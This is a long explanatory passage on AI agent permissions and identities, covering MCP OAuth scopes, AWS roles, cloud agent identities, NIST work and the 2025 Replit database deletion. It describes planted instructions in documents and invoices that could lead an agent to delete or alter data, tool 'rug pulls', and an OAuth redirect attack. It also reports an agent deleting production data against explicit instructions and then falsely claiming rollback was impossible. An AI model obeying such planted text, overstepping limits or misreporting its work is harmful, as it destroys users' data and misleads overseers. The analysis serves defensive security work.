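The first consent screen can list far more permissions than the task needs. If the server's refusal names a scope, the client requests that scope. Otherwise, the client should request every scope in the server's `scopes_supported` list, if the server has published one. Under the protocol, that list should contain only the minimum scopes for basic use. But its name suggests a full catalogue, and if a developer fills it in that way, an assistant that needs one file will ask for permission to write, delete and share. Although the client has followed the rules, the user gets a long list of permissions to review when she wants to get on with her task.

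An MCP client can start with narrow permissions and gain more through step-up authorization. If the client's token doesn't cover an operation, the MCP server returns a 403 "Forbidden" error that names the missing scope. A client acting for a user should then ask the authorization server for that scope along with the ones it requested before.

Suppose the file store does name its scopes, and the secretary uses the assistant three times in one week:

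| Day | Task | Scope the file store demands | Scopes the client requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Fetch the board presentation | `files:read` | `files:read` |
| Wednesday | Save a one-page summary beside it | `files:write` | `files:read`, `files:write` |
| Friday | Remove three duplicate drafts | `files:delete` | `files:read`, `files:write`, `files:delete` |

Each request is reasonable, because the secretary wanted the assistant to save a summary and remove drafts, and it needs permission to write and delete files to do so. On Friday she has three duplicate drafts in mind, but unless the file store offers scopes for single folders, she is allowing the assistant to delete any file she could delete herself.

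The following Monday she asks for another summary. This doesn't require permission to delete anything, but the assistant uses Friday's token, which allows deletion. If one of the documents contains a planted instruction to clear the folder, the assistant might follow it, and the file store would carry out the deletion, which it would have rejected a week earlier.

Clients keep their old scopes when they request new ones because replacing them can cause an endless loop of authorization requests. Soormally, in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, describes this happening with an example client from MCP's official TypeScript kit. The client had permission to read employee records and tried to update one. The server required the write scope, so the client requested only that scope and lost permission to read. When its next read failed, it requested only the read scope and lost permission to write.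 The browser kept opening for a new authorization.

Under the specification at that time, servers were supposed to repeat the client's existing scopes in each demand. Soormally objected that a server can identify the scopes an operation needs but shouldn't have to track those a client has accumulated, and proposed that clients combine the scopes themselves. The July 2026 revision contains that rule, which fixes the loop but also recommends that every client acting for a user accumulate scopes.

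The rule's wording may widen grants a little further, because it refers to the scopes a client previously *requested*, which can include some the user refused. A client that applied it literally would ask the secretary again for a permission she had already turned down.

The specification describes no matching procedure for giving a scope back. The client can use its refresh token to obtain a narrower access token, but the refresh token keeps its full range. A developer could also have the client request a separate token for Friday's deletions and discard it afterwards. That would avoid both the loop and the accumulation, but the user would face another consent screen the next time. MCP allows this because its step-up procedure is a recommendation, but the developer has to build it.

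Refresh tokens let a client keep this wider access without asking the user to sign in again. A client may request one by adding the `offline_access` scope, and the authorization server decides whether to issue it. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) connects this with long-running work, in which an agent continues after the user has left and discovers along the way that it needs more privileges. An agent that spends six hours reconciling accounts can hardly stop every hour for its user to sign in. But the refresh token can remain valid after the job ends, and the section on the Salesloft Drift breach describes what can happen when someone steals such tokens.

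Step-up still has advantages over requesting every permission at the start. If the secretary had never asked for a deletion, her assistant would never have gained permission to delete. Each added permission also leaves a separate event that an auditor can find. Dissanayaka sees the weakness in the user's approval, which is still a click on a consent screen designed for ordinary software. OAuth has no information about what the user wanted, so a person or another program has to judge whether the extra permission fits.

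### When the tools change after consent

OAuth records the user's consent once, and the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. The secretary's approval on Friday was based on what the file store could do that day, but the company that runs the file store can change its tools the following week.

Suppose the server adds a tool that shares a file with an outside address and allows anyone with `files:write` to use it. The secretary granted that scope to save a summary. The authorization rules tie her consent to scopes, not to a list of tools, so the new tool triggers no 403 and no consent screen. The agent can use it once the client fetches the updated tool list. A tool that needed a new scope would trigger another step-up request, so the protection depends on how finely the server's developers divide their scopes.

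Whether anyone notices a changed tool depends largely on the host. Under the July revision, a client gets notifications about changes to the tool list only if it opts in. It may also keep a saved copy of the list for as long as the server allows, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). A careful host could compare each new list with the last one and ask the user about any differences. A host that had stored the user's approval under a tool's name would keep approving the tool if its function changed but its name stayed the same.

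Security researchers call such a change a "rug pull" when it is malicious. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), an audit of servers on the public internet, tested for unannounced changes to tool names or input formats by requesting a server's tool list twice, either 30 seconds apart or before and after calling a tool. It reports 47 servers with some form of "tool poisoning", but that category also covers malicious text in tool descriptions, and the paper gives no separate count for rug pulls. A 30-second test would miss a server that waited a week to make the change. A remote server's operator can also change what a tool does without changing the list, because the code runs on someone else's computer, not the user's.

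Some checks can happen at the time of the call. A server can pause during an operation and return a question for the user, such as whether she wants to delete these files, and the client repeats the call with her answer. In the July announcement, the head of product at the database company Supabase welcomed this as a way to confirm a query that would delete data. The revision also puts the tool's name in the header of each web request, so a company that routes its agents' traffic through a gateway can block one tool and allow another, even if both use the same scope. But the first check works only if the server asks and the host passes the question to a person, and the second requires the company to have a gateway and a policy for it.

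### Enterprise-managed authorization

In a company with 2,000 employees and ten servers, the standard procedure could lead to 20,000 consent decisions. Some employees would connect the wrong account, and the security team would have no single place to see what employees had approved. Enterprise-managed authorization, an optional extension to MCP, moves these decisions to an administrator.

It relies on the company's identity provider, the system where employees sign in to all their work software. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* describes the exchange. An employee signs in as usual. When the host later needs a server, the identity provider checks the administrator's policy and signs a short-lived statement that this employee may reach this server through this client. The client trades the statement for an access token at the server's authorization server. *Identity Assertion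 Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2025), a draft internet standard, defines the underlying method.

According to Anthropic's documentation, the connector is available to the user once an administrator has enabled it. The user doesn't see a browser window or consent page. Okta (2026), the first supported identity provider, announced the arrangement for Claude in June 2026, with servers from Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. The extension works only if all the parties support it, and Atlassian described its support as a private beta.

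The extension mainly gives administrators more control. They can tie access to existing groups and roles, see it in one record, and prevent employees from connecting a personal account to a work tool. They can also stop new tokens in one place when someone leaves, although a token already in use might work until it expires. Model Context Protocol presents the extension as a remedy for repeated consent prompts. Losing those prompts may not matter much if people were approving them by reflex, as many users of coding agents admit to doing.

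The drawback of the managed arrangement is that the person whose data is involved no longer decides what can access it. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* page calls user-driven consent ideal for consumer applications because it gives individuals that control. Under the managed arrangement, an employee might not know that her assistant can read the notes from her meetings until it quotes them.

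The grant is also no longer tied to a task. Under the standard procedure, an employee typically connects a server when she wants something from it. Here, every server that the administrator has enabled for her connects at first login, whether or not she ever uses it. If the administrator enables all seven launch servers, her agent could carry information between 21 pairs of services from the start. Her groups and roles limit each connection, but her employer assigned them to cover her whole job, so an agent that needs one design file for an afternoon can receive access meant for a year of her work.

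The server can still narrow this access. Atlassian checks the identity provider's statement, then issues its own token with its own scopes. An administrator could also enable servers only for small groups. But a policy that covers thousands of people is likely to grant as much access as the busiest of them need, and nobody sees a consent screen that might make them reconsider.

### Measurements of live servers

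Two research projects in 2026 examined how remote servers control access in practice. Their headline figures look contradictory, largely because they counted different things.

Zhou and colleagues, of Fudan University and Central South University, collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines that index devices on the internet, then sent each an opening MCP message. This left 7,973 live servers, and a manual check of 100 found only one that wasn't an MCP server. Of the 7,973, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 29.00% relied on a static token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

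Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers that make up the 40.55%, and most were tests or demonstrations without apparent sensitive data. One, however, was a company's internal customer database that its operators had exposed by mistake. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

Padilla's July 2026 audit drew on eleven sources, including code-sharing sites, MCP directories and records of website certificates. It confirmed 640 live servers, tested 414 of them and found that 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth. That figure includes servers that required a static key, although Padilla in places describes the whole group as unauthenticated. The closest figure in the larger study is 69.55%, the share of servers that used either no authentication or a static key.

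The remaining gap probably comes from how Padilla selected servers. The audit left out those that answered the opening message with an authentication error. A server that follows MCP's procedure refuses the first request with such an error and points to its metadata, so the audit excluded many of the servers most likely to use OAuth. In the one scan for which Padilla reports the number, 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without a credential, a lower share than in the larger study.

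| | What the researchers examined | Main result | What the design leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Source code of 2,562 applications from one directory | 56% contained network functions and 48% system functions | Whether anyone was running the code |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | 41% open, 29% static key, 30% OAuth | Private networks and servers behind some protective services |
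| Padilla | 414 live remote servers | 92% without OAuth | Servers that answered with an authentication error |

Neither survey of live servers weighted them by use. A student's abandoned demonstration counts as much as a service that thousands of companies connect to, and the secretary's file store would probably be on a private network that neither project could scan. The percentages describe what someone scanning the public internet would find, not the share of agents' connections that lack protection.

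A server can also implement OAuth badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. On 114 of the servers, anyone could register a new client and choose where the server would send its authorization codes. An attacker could register a client, send the secretary a link and wait for her to approve the request on the genuine consent page. The server would then send the code to the attacker, so she would have granted access to the attacker's software. On 72 servers, the consent page didn't show where the code would go, so even a careful reader couldn't have noticed the attack.

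The figure of 119 out of 119 may overstate how common flaws are among MCP servers. The researchers tested only servers that let clients register themselves, because they couldn't automate tests of the others, and the most common flaw occurs in self-registration. They also had to exclude 316 servers with strict company access controls, which were presumably among the better defended. Ordinary OAuth services don't do much better by a similar measure. In a 2022 study by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, cited by Zhou and colleagues, 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. The July revision of MCP deprecates self-registration in favour of identification by web address, but existing servers can keep the old method for now.

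Padilla's most serious finding was that the 640 confirmed servers offered 687 tools that appeared, from their names and descriptions, to run shell commands. Padilla reports that these tools required no authentication, so anyone who could reach one could probably run commands on the machine behind it. The exact number is uncertain because Padilla worked alone and identified the tools mostly by their labels.

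Padilla confirmed 464 servers on Tuesday 21 July, and by that Friday 193 of them no longer answered as MCP servers. Padilla attributes most of the losses to temporary deployments, such as previews and test runs. Only nine of the 41 servers that Padilla had rated critical had stopped answering.

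## Cloud roles and service accounts: the identity an agent runs under

A coding agent on a laptop works under its user's account, and a connected assistant uses tokens its user has approved. An agent hosted in the cloud may start with no user present, so it needs an identity that doesn't depend on one. On Amazon Web Services (AWS) this is usually a role, and on Google Cloud a service account. Both are non-human identities that remain until someone deletes them.

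Suppose an online shop hosts an agent on AWS to process invoices from its suppliers. When an invoice arrives in a storage folder, AWS starts the agent and passes it the file's name. The agent reads the invoice and records the supplier, amount and due date in a table that the accounts team uses to make payments. This job only requires reading one folder and writing to one table. The agent's role determines whether it can do anything else in the shop's AWS account.

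### What a role consists of

An identity and access management (IAM) role is a set of permissions that a program can assume for a limited session. AWS calls the role of a hosted program its execution role. An administrator defines it with two short documents.

The *trust policy* specifies who may assume the role. If the shop hosts its agent on Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, that is AgentCore. The administrator can add a condition that lets AgentCore assume the role only on behalf of the shop's own AWS account. Without this condition, another AgentCore customer might get the service to use the shop's role, which is a version of Hardy's confused deputy.

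The *permissions policy* sets out what a program can do once it has assumed the role. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026), a study of cloud permissions, breaks a policy statement into four components: the identity that receives the permission, the resource, the actions, and an effect, which is either allow or deny. An administrator can also add conditions, such as an expiry date for the permission. But AWS checks each request separately and keeps no running count, so a policy can't set a limit such as fifty entries a day.

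A role has no password. When AgentCore assumes it, AWS issues temporary session credentials, which usually expire within hours, and the agent's software uses them to sign its requests. The hosting service fetches new ones before the old ones expire. Although each credential is short-lived, the agent has standing access, because AWS will issue new credentials for the role whenever the agent starts, even years after the accounts team has moved to another system. The short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but it doesn't restrict what the agent can do while the credential is valid.

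The credentials are also available throughout the environment, not only to particular tools. If the shop gives the agent a tool for running code there, that code can normally use the credentials for any operation the role permits.

### How AWS decides on a request

AWS refuses every request unless a policy allows it. When the agent asks to read an invoice, AWS collects all the policies that apply and works through them roughly as follows:

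1. *Explicit denials.* If any policy denies the operation, AWS refuses it, however specific the rule that allows it. Claude Code treats its deny rules in the same way.
2. *Organisation policies.* A company can set a ceiling on what anyone in a whole AWS account may do. The operation has to fall under it.
3. *Permissions boundary.* An administrator can put a similar ceiling on a single role.
4. *Session policy.* Whoever starts the session can supply a policy that narrows the role for that session only.
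5. *Permissions policy.* The role's own policy has to allow the operation.

The ceilings in steps 2 to 4 don't grant anything. If *P* is the set of operations that the permissions policy allows, *O*, *B* and *S* are the sets under the organisation, boundary and session ceilings, and *D* is the set of explicit denials, the agent can perform

(*P* ∩ *O* ∩ *B* ∩ *S*) \ *D*,

which means everything that is in all four of the first sets and not in *D*. Where the shop hasn't set a ceiling, that set drops out of the formula. (A storage bucket or a table can also have a policy of its own, which can deny access or, in some cases, grant access that the role's policy doesn't. The formula leaves this out.)

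A ceiling is useful because one person can set it while another writes the permissions policy. If the security team sets a boundary that excludes deletion, a developer who later writes a careless policy for the invoice agent can't let the agent delete anything. But AWS doesn't require anyone to set a boundary.

AWS either allows or denies each request. It has no equivalent of Claude Code's "ask" rule, which pauses a request until a person approves it. It also doesn't check what is in the invoice or the agent's reason for making an entry. If the shop wants a person to confirm any invoice above €10,000, the agent's own software or the accounts system has to enforce that.

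### Two policies for the same job

A narrow permissions policy for the invoice agent could read:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::supplier-invoices/incoming/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "dynamodb:PutItem",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-west-1:111122223333:table/invoice-register"
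    }
  ]
}
```

S3 is Amazon's file storage and DynamoDB is one of its databases. The long strings identify one folder and one table. A developer in a hurry could write this policy instead:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["s3:*", "dynamodb:*"],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The agent would process invoices equally well under either. (Both omit the permissions for calling a language model and writing logs, which would be the same.)

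| | Narrow policy | Wildcard policy |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read files in the incoming-invoices folder | Read, overwrite or delete any file in any of the account's buckets |
| Database | Write entries to the invoice table | Read, change or delete the contents of every table |
| Settings | None | Delete whole tables and change who can access a bucket |
| Things added later | New invoices in that folder | Every bucket and table the shop ever creates, and every operation AWS adds to the two services |

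The last row best shows how an agent's authority can grow without anyone editing its policy or considering the agent. If another team stores customers' addresses in a new bucket next spring, the invoice agent will be able to read them from the first day.

Invoices come from outside the company, so an attacker could plant an instruction in one. Under the wildcard policy, an agent that followed it could delete the shop's customer records. Under the narrow policy it couldn't, but it could still write a false entry to the table the accounts team pays from. It could also replace a genuine entry, because `PutItem` overwrites an existing item with the same key, and IAM has no separate permission for adding an item without overwriting. As with calendar scopes, the service's list of operations limits how narrow a grant can be.

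A developer who starts with a narrow policy will probably see the agent fail several times, with an "access denied" error for each permission she forgot. A wildcard policy avoids those errors. She may intend to tighten it later, but she won't get an error to remind her, because excess permissions don't cause the agent to fail.

### How much access ordinary cloud software has and needs

Yeboah-Duako and Datta measured the gap between granted and required permissions in 789 open-source applications containing 1,293 functions. The applications run on AWS Lambda, which starts small programs on demand. They are conventional programs, not agents, but they run under the same kind of role. The researchers built a tool, PrivLess, that reads an application's source code, lists its calls to AWS services, looks up the permission each call needs, and compares the result with the policy the developer wrote.

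Of the 789 applications, 376 (47.7%) had permissions they didn't need. The developers had granted 538,390 permissions in total, counting every operation a wildcard covers, and the code needed 1,896. A few very broad policies account for most of that difference, so the medians describe a typical application better. They were nine permissions granted and one needed.

The study calls wildcards the primary driver of excess permissions, and by number of permissions they are. The 184 applications with a wildcard in their list of actions held about 98% of all the permissions granted. But the study's rates for each group imply that only about 109 of the 376 applications with excess permissions had such a wildcard. In the other 267 or so, about 71%, developers had listed the permissions one by one and still granted too many.

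In one of the case studies, a single policy gave all five functions of a task-management application the same six database permissions, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them. Each function needed only one of the six. Another application had 570 permissions, of which 517 were for a deployment tool that its functions didn't use while running. A third had 126 for an image-recognition service that its code never called. In each case someone may have had a reason for the extra permissions, such as a planned feature, and no error occurred when that reason went away.

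The most common shortcut was to share one policy among all of an application's functions, which 699 applications (88.6%) did. In 354 applications, at least one permission covered any resource in the account, so a permission to read files, for example, would apply to every bucket.

Permissions can also widen without any action by the customer. AWS can revise the ready-made policies it publishes for customers to use in place of their own. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recall that in December 2021 AWS mistakenly added permission to read stored files to the policy for its support service. The policy was meant to allow access only to information about the files.

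PrivLess can't follow calls that go through some outside libraries or bypass Amazon's software kit, so it probably counts some necessary permissions as excess. When the researchers tested the reduced policies on a few of the applications, one function broke for this reason. The applications came from GitHub repositories with at least ten stars, and companies' private systems may have better or worse policies. The findings are still good evidence that people who write cloud policies by hand tend to grant too much, even when the program's needs are fixed and visible in its code.

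PrivLess could analyse the invoice agent in the same way if its only tools were "read invoice" and "add entry", because code defines what those tools do. It couldn't do this for an agent with a shell or a general-purpose AWS tool, because such an agent chooses its calls as it works. The operator could remove the permissions the agent hasn't used so far, but a rare task, such as one done at the end of the financial year, might then fail because it needs one of them.

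### Passing roles and editing policies

Some permissions, most clearly the permission to edit policies, let their holder obtain others. An identity that can rewrite its own permissions policy has, in effect, every permission it could write there, up to whatever ceilings apply. If it can edit the trust policy of a more powerful role, it can also gain that role's permissions by adding itself to the list of those who may assume the role.

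Permission to pass roles is a less obvious source of authority. Many cloud services run jobs for their customers, and each job needs its own role. Whoever sets up the job chooses the role, and AWS checks that they have permission to pass it to the service. Suppose the shop has a second agent that deploys software and may pass any role in the account. Even if its own policy doesn't let it read any customer records, it can set up a job under a role with access to the whole database and decide what the job does. The agent never holds that role's credentials, but its effective authority includes the role's permissions.

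A reviewer could easily miss this, because the deployment agent's policy would contain only one modest-looking line about it, with no mention of customer records. To find out what the agent can do, the reviewer has to check every role it can pass or assume, then every role those roles can pass or assume, and so on. Somebody who adds a powerful role for an unrelated project extends the deployment agent's authority without changing its policy, just as the Tymshare staff made correct code wrong by adding a licence.

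An administrator can't always refuse an agent permission to pass roles, because an agent that deploys software has to give a role to each new program. The administrator can limit the permission to named roles and particular services, and can set a permissions boundary that the agent can't change. Organisation policies offer a further safeguard because they apply to the whole account.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta report that 93 applications in their sample held escalation permissions and only 19 needed them. Their figures don't agree with one another. They give the 93 as 18.8%, though 93 of 789 is 11.8%, and elsewhere they put the share of applications with such permissions at 21.4%. The true share is probably between one in nine and one in five.

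### The cloud providers' agent identities

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have introduced identities specifically for agents. They revise these services often. The details here are from late 2025, when parts of Google's and Microsoft's services were still in preview.

On AWS, an agent in AgentCore has two identities. Its execution role gives it access to resources within AWS. AgentCore also creates a "workload identity" for each agent it hosts, which the agent uses to obtain tokens for outside services such as a mail or document provider. A new role permits nothing until somebody attaches a policy. But set-up tools can create both together, so a developer may never read what the policy allows. AWS doesn't require a role to have a named human owner. Deleting the agent leaves its execution role in place, because the role is a separate object that other programs may be using.

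When a customer starts using Google Cloud's virtual machines, Google creates a default service account, and programs on those machines run under it unless someone chooses another. For years Google automatically gave this account the Editor role, which permits changes to most resources in the customer's project. If a developer put an agent on one of these machines without choosing an account for it, the agent could therefore change most resources in the project. Google stopped granting the role by default for organisations created from May 2024 onwards, but the grant continues for older ones unless an administrator changes the setting.

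Google's newer agent identities avoid this problem because each belongs to only one hosted agent. The operator requests one when deploying the agent, and an administrator then grants the identity roles. The identity lasts as long as the agent does. If the operator doesn't request one, the agent runs under a service account, which other agents in the project may share.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID extends the directory in which many companies keep their employees' accounts. Each agent identity comes from a "blueprint", a template for agents of one kind, and an administrator can stop every agent made from a blueprint by disabling it. Microsoft also blocks agents from holding some of the most powerful administrator roles. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, agents under development in the same project share an identity, and each gets its own when it is published. The developer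 then has to grant permissions to the new identity, because the old ones don't carry over. This is a nuisance, but it gives the developer a reason to reconsider the permissions before the agent goes live.

| | Who creates the identity | What it can do at first | Human owner on record | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS role for AgentCore | The operator, or a set-up tool | Nothing until someone attaches a policy | None required | Someone deletes the role |
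| Google default service account | Google | Formerly most changes in a project; nothing by default in newer organisations | None required | Someone disables or deletes it |
| Google agent identity | Google, at the operator's request | What an administrator grants | None required | With the agent |
| Microsoft Entra agent identity | An administrator, a developer or a Microsoft product | What an administrator grants, plus anything inherited from the blueprint | A sponsor | Someone disables the identity or its blueprint |

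Of these arrangements, only Microsoft's requires a sponsor, a person who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. This can prevent abandoned identities only if sponsors review the agents under their name, and a manager with forty agents may well renew them all without checking them.

A separate identity lets administrators set, examine and withdraw an agent's permissions without affecting anything else, but it doesn't make those permissions narrow. If an administrator gives Google's agent identity the Editor role, the agent can do as much damage as it could under the old default.

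### Shared, borrowed and dedicated identities

Companies use three main arrangements for agents, and the differences are clearest when something goes wrong. Suppose the accounts team finds that someone changed a supplier's bank details at 02:14 on Sunday.

If the invoice agent runs under a *shared service account*, the log shows an account that the agent shares with, for example, a reporting program and an old backup script. The shop then has to compare timings and other records to find out which of them made the change. Disabling the account would stop the agent, but also the reports and backups. The team may therefore hesitate when it should act, particularly if nobody is sure what else uses the account.

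If an agent runs under an employee's identity, the log records its actions as hers. Suppose an agent using the account of Maria, who works in accounts, changes bank details while she is asleep. The log shows that Maria made the change, and no one can tell from the log alone that she didn't. Disabling her account stops the agent but also stops her own work. If she moves to another department, the agent may gain the access that comes with her new job, or stop working because it loses the access that came with her old one.

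With a *dedicated identity*, the invoice agent appears by name in the log, and the shop can disable that identity in a minute without affecting anyone else. The log still doesn't show who or what prompted the change. AWS lets whoever starts a session label it, so the shop could record the invoice that triggered each run or the employee who asked for it, but somebody has to build the labeling.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose a stricter version of the dedicated identity. They argue that an agent shouldn't impersonate a user or an ordinary service, and should act only with authority that a user has delegated to it. The system would check every action against both the agent's identity and the delegation. An agent working for a junior employee would then have less access than the same agent working for the finance director. This works better for assistants than for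 the invoice agent, which starts when a file arrives. Someone in accounts would have to delegate the authority in advance, and the delegation would look much like a role that names the person who granted it.

Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports how common these arrangements are, from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body that promotes good security practice. The alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Aembit, which sells software for managing the identities of agents and other programs, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. When asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it acts, respondents answered as follows:

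| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| A dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The answers add up to 174%, which means many organisations use more than one arrangement. The largest category, workload identity, is the hardest to interpret because such an identity can belong to a single agent or to an application that runs several. Baron concludes that most agents don't operate as distinct identities, but the survey counted organisations, not agents. A company with 200 agents under their own identities and one under a shared account could have chosen both answers.

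The survey's most quoted figure is the 68% behind the title of the Cloud Security Alliance's announcement, *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions*. That figure includes everyone except the 32% who said they could distinguish the two "very clearly", so it presumably includes some who can do so fairly well. In answer to another question, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or person behind them, although only 25% agreed strongly. Many companies can probably reconstruct what happened, but it would take some effort.

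When asked how they would revoke an agent's access, almost half of respondents (49%) said they would disable its identity, and the same share said they would revoke its session tokens. But 42% would shut down the agent's computing environment, which stops the agent but leaves its permissions in place for the next agent to use. A third (33%) would change the agent's access policies in real time, 21% relied only on manual intervention, and 7% had no clear way to revoke access. Respondents could choose several answers. Only 29% were very confident that they could quickly cut off a misbehaving agent.

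One reason may be that no particular team is responsible for agents' access. Security teams were in charge of it in 28% of organisations, developers in 21% and IT departments in 19%. Only 9% gave the job to the team that manages identities, and another 9% had no clear owner. Some 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. This is opinion, collected in a survey whose sponsor has a product meant to solve that problem, but it is consistent with what Yeboah-Duako and Datta measured in ordinary cloud software. Some answers may also describe plans rather than practice, since 18% of respondents said their organisations used no agents.

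### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to work out how companies should handle these identities. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. As a concept paper, it consists largely of questions for the public and imposes no requirements.

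Several of its questions concern difficulties already seen with the invoice agent and the deployment agent. It asks how to establish least privilege when the operator may not be able to predict, at deployment, which actions an agent will need. It also asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and how to connect that identity with the person who authorised an action. Another question is how to handle an agent that gains access to new tools and combines data from several sources, since a user might have the right to see each source but not the combined answer. This is close to the problem Surapani and colleagues call aggregation bounds.

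Booth and colleagues mostly propose adapting existing standards, including OAuth and MCP. Two others are SPIFFE, which gives programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM, which automates the creation and removal of accounts. A company could use SCIM to remove an agent's identity from all its systems at once. The project was to focus on agents within companies and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. That makes the work more manageable, because a company controls both its own agents and the systems they use, but it excludes cases such as a customer's shopping agent contacting an online shop.

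The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a talk by one of the paper's authors. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) opened a series of posts about the subject by arguing that agents need the same foundation of identity as people and conventional programs. NIST has also pointed out that companies can already issue tightly scoped tokens that work at only one service, but that replacing old API keys with modern protocols doesn't automatically narrow access. For example, a company can move its invoice agent from a permanent key to temporary credentials and still attach the wildcard policy to the agent's role.

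Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed on 27 October with ten principles. Booth wrote the post with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the principles. Each agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and investigators should be able to trace it to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, with a person involved when the stakes are higher. The rules on what it may do should be separate from the model's decisions about what to attempt, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions.

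A shared service account clearly fails these principles, and so does an employee's borrowed identity. A dedicated AWS role with the narrow policy does better, but its access isn't temporary because the role remains after each task ends. The principles also cover consumer uses, which the concept paper had left for later. According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles.

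The project has moved more slowly than the products it covers. In mid-November 2026, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the public comments and invited more on a rolling basis, but the centre had not yet published the draft project description. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order in September.) The practice guide, with worked examples that a company could copy, is due only at the end of the project. Until then, administrators are choosing identities for their agents from the defaults that Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide.

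## The Replit database deletion: write access to production

Default settings matter even more on platforms whose customers have never administered a computer system. Replit is an online service where people build and publish applications by describing them to an agent. In July 2025, the agent deleted live data from a customer's application after the customer had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The agent was able to do this because Replit had connected it to the live database by default.

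### Development and production

Production is the system that customers use, together with its live data. Development is a separate copy, usually filled with invented records, where programmers can break things. Many companies also have a staging environment, which closely resembles production and is used for testing before release. Companies keep these environments separate because programmers often delete data while building software. A programmer who restructures a table may delete it and create it again, which does no harm if the table holds only invented customers.

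An application connects to its database with a connection string, a line of text containing the server's address, the database's name, a user name and a password. Programs commonly read it from an environment variable called `DATABASE_URL`. An agent building an application also needs this string to run the application and check that it works. It needs permission to create and delete tables too, since the structure of the data changes as the application grows. A finished application can mostly get by with permission to read and write rows.

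Suppose a florist uses an agent to build an order form. On the first day, the agent can delete every table in the database, but little would be lost because it contains only three test orders. Two weeks later, she publishes the form and customers start ordering. If the published form uses the same database, the agent can now delete customers' orders, even though she hasn't given it a new credential or changed a setting.

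Until the incident, Replit's applications "used a single database for both development and live customer data", as the company acknowledged in a later announcement, which PulseAugur reproduces. In an earlier forum thread, *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a newcomer asked how to avoid overwriting live data with the next version of an application. The reply said that Replit didn't directly allow separate databases and suggested keeping two sets of tables in the same one. That might have prevented some accidents, but an agent with the shared password could still have changed both sets.

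### What the agent deleted

Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, spent nine days building an application with Replit's agent. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 models, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*. SaaStr's own account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr also admits that nobody on its side had realised that the preview and the live application shared a database.

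The events just before the deletion are less clear. The agent told Lemkin that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared it. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent as then telling him that it had run `npm run db:push` without his permission because it had "panicked". A script with that name usually changes the database's structure to match the one described in the code, and it can drop tables in the process. But if the database already looked empty when the agent ran the script, something else may have emptied it first.

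A model produced both statements when its user demanded an explanation, and neither is a log. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" A model can easily agree with a question like that, whatever happened. The Stack points out that Lemkin also didn't publish his full prompts or the whole sequence of events.

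Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, provided better evidence in a post of 20 July, which NDTV reproduces. He wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database", called this unacceptable, offered a refund and promised a postmortem. Both sides therefore agree that the agent deleted production data and that its access made this possible, though the exact command remains uncertain.

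SaaStr did recover the data. Replit was already saving checkpoints, which are snapshots of a project that its owner can restore. Neon, the company that then hosted Replit's databases, had described them as covering both code and data. But the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. SaaStr says this false claim nearly stopped it from recovering the data, and attributes the claim partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation. The Stack is less sympathetic, because Replit's quick-start guide said that a rollback also reverts database changes. Still, a customer who can't program and has just lost a database will probably ask the agent for help first, and this agent was able to delete the data without having reliable information about how to restore it.

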